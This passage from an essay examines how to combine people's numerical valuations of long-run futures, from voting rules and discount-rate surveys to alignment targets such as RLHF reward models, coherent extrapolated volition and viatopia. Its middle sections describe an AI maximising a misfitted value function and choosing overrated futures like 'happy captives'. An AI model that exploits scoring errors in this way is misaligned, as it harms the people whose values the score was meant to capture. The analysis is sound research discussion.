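Lying to influence the result is an old problem in voting. In the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, candidates get points for their position on each voter's list, so voters can hurt a strong rival by ranking him last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended the same method centuries earlier, advised that voters first swear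 to tell the truth. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on normalisation with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, states that people can gain by lying under every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

A limit on the answers would restrain exaggeration, but it would also prevent Carla from reporting a sincere value above the limit. The choice of limit can also decide the result. If the questionnaire accepted nothing above 100, Carla would write 100 and the utopia would win by 300 to 130. With a limit of 1,000, the AI civilisation would win by 1,030 to 300. The result changes at a limit of 270, a number with no moral significance.

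Medians are harder to manipulate. Carla can write 101 or a billion for the AI civilisation, and the median stays at 20. Someone who wants the median to be as close to her own view as possible can't do better than tell the truth, because if her answer is already above the median, raising it has no effect. But when the aim is to choose between two futures, a respondent whose rating is the median for the future she wants to lose can still gain by lowering it. Medians also require a shared understanding of the numbers. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a voting method based on median grades, insist that voters need a common language of grades. If people have very different standards for a 20, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies again. Clearly described endpoints provide part of that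 common language.

Another possibility is to discourage exaggeration by letting people trade. Suppose the questionnaire asks who should run the Earth and who should settle distant galaxies, and each respondent has 100 points to divide between the two questions. Carla would probably put most of hers on the galaxies and Ana most of hers on the Earth. Ana might then get a human Earth and Carla her galaxies. Both would prefer that to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. A respondent who insists that both questions are supremely important can put only 50 points on each. People can still bluff about what they would accept, and trading works only for futures that can be divided, which excludes extinction.

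### Whose answers count

The make-up of the sample can matter as much as the rule. If a fourth respondent shares Carla's values, the AI civilisation wins by 2.30 to 2.02 with equal ranges and by 4.95 to 4.58 with equal variances, and its median rises from 20 to 5,010. In a large survey where everyone else is split evenly between Ana's view and Ben's, people like Carla would need to make up 46% of the sample for the AI civilisation to win with equal ranges, 48% with equal variances and half with medians. Less than 1% would be enough if the researcher adds raw numbers.

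People may be included because they are good judges of the question or because they have interests at stake, and these reasons lead to different samples. Good judgement is a reason to ask experts, but it isn't clear which ones. Moral philosophers know better than most people what follows from a view about population size, so they may avoid some contradictions. But they disagree about which view is right, and a panel of total utilitarians would give Carla's answer almost unanimously. Expertise is more useful for the factual questions behind the values, such as whether a certain kind of AI would be conscious. Specialists could settle those questions before everybody is asked for the value.

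If people's answers count because their interests are at stake, willingness to answer is a poor test of who should count. Sen makes this point about voting. People who don't vote have no direct influence, but he argues that a judgement about social welfare can't simply ignore the interests of less assertive people. Almost everyone with a stake in the long-run future is unable to take part, because they don't exist yet.

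Imagining an electorate that includes future people doesn't solve the problem of their absence. Harsanyi's theorem, as Greaves presents it, assumes a fixed population, but different futures contain different people. Suppose each future's inhabitants could vote, and all of them preferred the future in which they exist. An AI civilisation with ten times as many minds as common-sense utopia would then win by ten to one, even if those minds were dull or lonely. The count would mean even less if anyone could copy digital minds, because each copy would add another vote for the same opinion.

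A researcher could instead ask some respondents to answer as proxies for future humans and others as proxies for digital minds. This would at least make respondents consider these groups. But the proxies would have to guess what such beings want, and the researcher would still have to decide how many proxies each group gets. Giving half the proxies to digital minds assumes that their interests matter a great deal, which is part of what Ana and Carla disagree about.

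Even a perfect report of what future beings want might mislead. Sen warns that people who suffer lasting deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies, without being any less deprived. The worry is stronger for designed minds, since AIs built to enjoy servitude might sincerely give their own civilisation 100.

### Averages that nobody can score

Researchers often average forecasts. A good mathematical reason to do so is that the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the forecasters' squared errors. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 20% and 90%, for an average of 40%. If the event happens, the squared error of the average is 0.36, while the three forecasters' squared errors average 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.16 and 0.29.

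Once the outcomes of enough questions are known, a researcher can identify the best forecasters and give their answers more weight. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, but the people who make such forecasts can build a record on other questions.

No event will show whether the AI civilisation was worth 10 or 10,000. If it came about, observers could check whether the AIs were conscious, how many there were and how they lived, but Ana and Carla could agree on all of those facts and still keep their numbers. A researcher therefore can't learn from experience whether to give Carla more weight than Ana, or whether medians work better than means. If there is a true value, averaging may still cancel out some errors, but nobody can check whether it has. If there isn't, the average is a compromise between people who want different things, and it has to be justified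 as fair rather than accurate.

The two interpretations can call for different ways of combining the answers. If all three respondents are estimating one true ratio between the AI civilisation and the utopia, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the natural summary is the geometric mean, which Sempere used for his researchers' ratios. For the AI civilisation this is the cube root of 10 × 20 × 10,000, or about 126, which is higher than the utopia's 100. If the three are instead negotiating a compromise, Ana and Ben have no reason to accept a rule that lets one person's extreme answer outweigh both of theirs.

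## Using the numbers to set the aims of AI

An alignment target defines success for the people who align an AI. It can be somebody's wishes, a set of values, or a procedure for working out what to do. If Ana, Ben and Carla had to agree on a target, they could give the AI their combined numbers and tell it to bring about the highest-scoring future it can. They could also use the numbers more modestly, for example to find out exactly where they disagree.

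Governments already use a number of this kind when they make decisions about the distant future, and surveys of experts helped to shape it.

### What happened with discount rates

The social discount rate is the annual rate at which a government reduces the weight it gives to future costs and benefits. £1 in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) combined the opinions of 2,160 economists. According to *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014), Weitzman asked them which rate people should use for projects to limit climate change and invited them to go by "gut feeling". Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

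Weitzman turned each rate r into a discount factor, e^(−rH), which is today's value of £1 that arrives in H years, and averaged the factors rather than the rates. Suppose one economist answers 1% and another 7%. Their combined rate is 4% for next year, 1.7% for a century ahead and 1.2% for 400 years ahead. After a century, the first economist's factor is about 400 times the second's, so the average depends almost entirely on her answer. Carla had the same advantage when the researcher added raw numbers. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run as a dictatorship of the patient, and defends it by arguing that people with high rates hardly care what happens then. But someone with a high rate may have a firm view about the distant future, namely that people alive now should come first.

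Weitzman's question also did not make clear whether he wanted a forecast of interest rates or a judgement about what people today owe future generations. If the answers are forecasts, each additional expert reduces the uncertainty about one true figure, and the combined rate hardly falls over longer horizons. If they are ethical judgements, adding respondents only measures the disagreement more precisely, and Freeman and Groom think the steep decline in Weitzman's rate is defensible. In their calculations, the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon is about three times as large under the ethical reading as under the forecast reading.

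Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, avoided this ambiguity by asking more than 200 academics who had published on discounting for their forecasts and value judgements separately. The rates these experts recommended still ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%, but 77% of them said they could accept 2%. Researchers surveying people about futures could also ask which ratings each person could accept, since two people who rate the AI civilisation at 10 and 40 might both be willing to work with 25.

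The researchers also put each expert's forecasts and value judgements into the standard formula for the discount rate. The result matched the expert's recommended rate in only 36 cases, and averaged 1.2 percentage points higher. Many experts had reasons for departing from the formula, such as uncertainty about economic growth or the growing scarcity of nature. If a researcher calculated the value of a future from someone's separate views on happiness, freedom and population, the result could differ from that person's overall judgement for similarly good reasons.

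Freeman and Groom call Weitzman's survey highly influential. By 2014 the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments recommended discount rates that decline with time. Britain used its declining rates to assess the High Speed 2 railway and to budget for dismantling old nuclear power stations. Freeman, Groom and Pizer considered whether the United States should follow Britain and France.

Critics asked what gave economists the authority to decide. Drupp and colleagues cite the economist Partha Dasgupta's call for a more "democratic" approach, and other writers' preference for "genuine specialists". They defend the use of experts by arguing that experts have spent far more time on the problem than the public has. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues doubted that economists have any special expertise in the ethics, so in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different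 reasons* (2023) they put similar questions to philosophers. Twenty-nine responded, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, and as a group they also strongly supported 2%. The co-author Ben Groom said in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that this agreement would help build support for new guidance in the US government.

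People who agreed on 2% held different views about how ethics should enter climate policy. A finance ministry can still use the figure, because it needs only a single number and can revise it later. An AI that applied people's values to futures nobody had rated would also need their reasons. Two respondents might both rate the AI civilisation at 50, one because the AIs are happy and the other because they preserve human knowledge. They would disagree about a civilisation of happy AIs that had lost that knowledge.

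### Uses that tolerate errors

Numbers that are only used to find disagreements don't have to be very accurate. If Ana's 10 and Carla's 10,000 come from different beliefs about whether AIs are conscious, a follow-up question can reveal this even if both figures are rough. Anchoring does little harm as long as everyone saw the same opening number, and nobody has to compare Ana's units with Carla's. Undefined endpoints would still ruin the exercise, because people who agree could then give answers as different as 90 and 0.1.

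Researchers could also check whether a proposed target ranks clear cases as people do. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines an AI that learns to make people smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Nearly everyone would rank that future far below common-sense utopia, so a target that ranks it higher fails the check. The check needs only the order of people's answers, which anchoring and a cramped rating line mostly preserve. It is unreliable if the descriptions leave out a fact that would reverse the order, such as whether the AIs in a contented civilisation feel anything. Passing is also weak evidence that a target is good, because thousands of targets would rank the utopia above the smiley faces.

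Funders who choose between research on survival and research on better futures need to know roughly how much each could gain, as well as which could gain more. With an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the surviving futures gains 36 times as much as removing all risk to survival if those futures average 10% of the best. The ratio is 76 if they average 5% and 16 if they average 20%, so an error of a factor of two doesn't change which problem is larger. Confusion about what the top of the scale means can change the answer. If survival always led to common-sense utopia, the two gains would be equal for someone who values that utopia at 80% of the best feasible future, while perfecting the surviving futures would gain about 40,000 times as much for someone who values it at 0.01%. Funders who get this wrong can at least correct it in the next round of grants.

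Valuations could also help designers list futures that an AI must never bring about. If one respondent values a dystopia at −10 and another at −10,000, their answers can't be sensibly averaged, but they agree that it belongs on the list. Respondents' insensitivity to the number of victims also matters little, because a dystopia belongs on the list whether it has a billion victims or a trillion. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that preventing a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering humanity into one. The list may also need to include some futures that people would welcome but think nobody has the right to impose.

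Nearly every action carries some risk of disaster, however, so designers would have to decide how much risk the AI may take. Suppose a plan would raise the value of the future from 50 to 60 but might lead to the dystopia instead. Judging by expected value, the respondent who answered −10 would accept a risk of up to about 14%, and the one who answered −10,000 would accept up to about 0.1%. The size of the negative number therefore matters again, as do the difficulties of measuring it.

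### Why maximising is different

If an AI maximises people's numbers, those numbers must be right for every future it could bring about, including futures that nobody has rated. Suppose respondents rate three futures in which happiness and freedom each have a level from 0 to 10, and the two levels are equal in all three. The last three columns of the table show value functions that fit these ratings perfectly, and then the values they give to a fourth future that nobody rated.

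| Future | Happiness | Freedom | 10 × happiness | 5 × happiness + 5 × freedom | 10 × the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated: poor | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rated: fair | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rated: good | 8 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Not rated: happy captives | 10 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

A researcher who chose the first function would find no error in it. But an AI that maximised it would choose the happy captives, which score 100, over the good future, which scores 80. If people's values follow the last column, that choice is no better than extinction. Asking more people about the same three futures wouldn't help, because the researcher has to think of the captives before asking anyone about them.

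Yudkowsky describes the same danger by supposing that human psychology contains 245 drives and that somebody gives an AI rough versions of ten of them. The AI would disregard the other 235, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

Even errors that cancel out on average are a problem, because an AI that searches for the highest score tends to find futures that people have overrated. Suppose a thousand futures are all worth 50, and the fitted scores have independent, bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score would then be about 82 on average.

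A milder form of this problem occurs in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People choose the better of two responses, and developers fit a scoring function to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people compare only a small sample of responses. The function has to extend their judgements to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't asked.

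In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the only two possible responses are equally likely at first and deserve the same score, but one is scored 0.1 too high. Training raises that response's probability from 50% to about 52% if β is 1, and to more than 99.99% if β is 100.

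Developers keep β low to stop a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. A similar limit on an AI that shaped the future would keep the future close to familiar kinds of society. That would suit someone who values common-sense utopia at 80% of the best feasible future, but someone who values it at 0.01% would lose nearly all the value she hopes for.

### Futures that nobody could have rated

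The researcher could have asked about happy captives if she had thought of them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers options that humans could not imagine. No human can give an example of one, so he tells stories about ants that have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes.

In one story, the humans greatly enjoy killing anteaters. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters beside ant colonies to spear them. If the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans. But they have no concept of a farm, so no survey of ants could have ruled this out.

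More cautious instructions have other drawbacks. If the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a treatment for the fungus killing it, and many colonies collapse. If they must leave everything the ants hold sacred untouched, they devote the galaxy to protecting ants that stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist.

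In the last story, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, but its members disagree about how to do this. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, since the ants would have to be different creatures to understand the options. If the council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own ideas about what is good for them.

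These stories apply only to an AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass ants, and Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers are thinking of something less extreme. A weaker superintelligence might be able to explain new options to people, who could then rate them one by one. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture will let people understand more and more, but sees no reason to be confident that people can come to understand everything important.

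### Today's answers as evidence

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they understood far more, a task much like the ant council's. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, although he would say "A" in any survey. On this view, people's answers about futures are evidence about what the AI should aim for rather than the aim itself, so the AI can still use answers with defects such as anchoring if it can correct for them.

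Yudkowsky names three obstacles to working out what somebody would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a respondent's ratios conflict. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when her answer depends on which number she saw first. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her present self. If muddle and spread are too great, he says, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

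The more distant our future selves are from us, the less weight we should give their requests for action, but we should discount their warnings much less. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

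Extrapolation doesn't remove the problem of combining people's values. Yudkowsky wanted a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity to be able to outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, which requires comparing how strongly different people care. Later in the same essay he moved such rules out of the AI's starting instructions, because they might make it too hard to replace a bad procedure. The AI's first task would be to find out what procedure people want.

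The result might also depend on which arguments the imagined respondents hear, just as a single reminder changed many people's answers about extinction. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether people have any "true" values behind their changeable answers. They warn that someone with the power to correct answers could use it to remove inconvenient ones.

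Researchers could at least test short extrapolations by having an AI predict how each respondent will value the AI civilisation after a month of reading and debate, then comparing its predictions with the respondents' later answers. They can't test a prediction of what someone would want after a thousand years. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

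### Voting on how AI should behave

Conitzer and colleagues would rather combine the judgements of actual people through an openly chosen voting rule. In one proposal, several people rank a model's possible responses, and the rule combines their rankings before training begins. In another, a program learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response. Developers then use these predictions to simulate a vote by a representative population and train the model on the winning response.

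Developers may use a voting rule without having chosen one. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. A response scores well if people usually prefer it to another response drawn at random. This favours widely acceptable responses over those that some people love and others hate.

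Adding a near-copy of one option can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 people prefer common-sense utopia to the AI civilisation and 40 prefer the AI civilisation. Someone then adds a second AI civilisation that everyone ranks just below the first. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, the utopia gets 120 points and the original AI civilisation wins with 140, even though 60% of people prefer the utopia. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so a model that generated futures for people to compare could produce many versions of one future.

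Conitzer and colleagues suggest building more than one AI when people disagree deeply, much as friends might split up and go to different restaurants. This could work well for chatbots, but many long-run futures can't be divided among people in this way.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to steer a model's values towards those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people drawn by lot to discuss a public question. They simulated the assembly using language models instead of citizens. The models played people with profiles taken from US census data, including age, job, income and ethnicity, and they discussed questions and stated preferences. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reproduce the assembly's answers. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7%, which is worse than guessing between two options, to 79.6%. Its political bias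 also fell visibly.

The experiment shows that training can move a model's stated preferences a long way towards a chosen target. It doesn't show that real citizens share those preferences, since the simulated citizens' answers may only reflect assumptions built into language models about people of a certain age and income. The trained model's answers still differed from the assembly's on about a fifth of the test questions. That much disagreement may be acceptable if the aim is to reduce bias, but an AI that maximised the resulting values could choose a future whose value had been overestimated.

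AI laboratories have also consulted real people. In 2023, Anthropic asked members of the public to help write principles for a model to follow, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than a thousand people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its own written rules. Both exercises were about how an assistant should behave, not how valuable whole futures would be. Someone can have firm opinions about how a chatbot should discuss politics without having considered whether a galaxy of AIs would be worth having.

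### Preferences or roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target, however fairly they are combined. People form preferences from reasons and values, which change over time and sometimes don't settle which of two options is better. Putting everything on one scale is reasonable for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality, but much less reasonable for an AI that would help run somebody's whole life.

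An answer may also express the wrong kind of preference. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, but they may still think that copying is wrong. Similarly, a respondent could give a utopia a high number because she would love to live in it, even though on reflection she thinks another future would be better overall.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI with standards for its role, which everyone affected would negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would help someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. They think it is far from clear how to put ideals such as coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They also oppose building a single AI that maximises humanity's combined preferences. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no developer with a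 realistic chance of building such an AI would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that the AI would concentrate enormous power.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a strong case against maximising fitted preferences, but standards for roles don't remove the need to judge futures. Nobody has a settled idea of what makes a good founder of a galactic civilisation. A billion well-behaved assistants could also together produce a poor future if each helped its user compete in a race that everybody would rather call off. The people negotiating the standards would need to consider the futures those standards could lead to, and survey answers could inform their judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for this, since they regard the preferences people state as "information" about what matters to them.

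### Aiming for a good position

MacAskill thinks society needs some idea of where it is heading but shouldn't choose a final destination yet. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage that leaves society well placed to reach a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. Similarly, people with very different ideals might all want wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill also wants society to keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

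He contrasts this with utopianism, whose ideal societies have often looked dreadful to later generations, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the latter gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

The exact definition of viatopia depends on cardinal values, although viatopia doesn't require a picture of the best future. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future, which is set at 100. A common-sense utopia that will never change therefore qualifies for someone who values it at 80, but not for someone who values it at 0.01. If a respondent puts a dystopia at −10,000, a 1% chance of it disqualifies a society even if the best feasible future is otherwise certain, because the expected value is 99 − 100, or −1. For people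 who reject cardinal values, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one instead. They would still have to agree on which futures are near-best.

One reader replied that people can't agree on anything important, so hoping for a consensus is itself utopian. Another asked whether a safe superintelligence wouldn't answer such questions far better than humans could. If so, people would still have to decide what to do until they had one, and how to tell that it was safe.

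People may find it easier to agree on an intermediate state than on a final one. Ana and Carla both have reason to find out whether AIs can be conscious before anyone fills galaxies with them. But Ana might be happy to wait indefinitely in a peaceful human society, while Carla would lose galaxies during the wait as the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. A survey could ask Carla what share of those galaxies she would give up for a better-informed decision, and ask Ana how large a chance of a future run by AIs she would accept in return.
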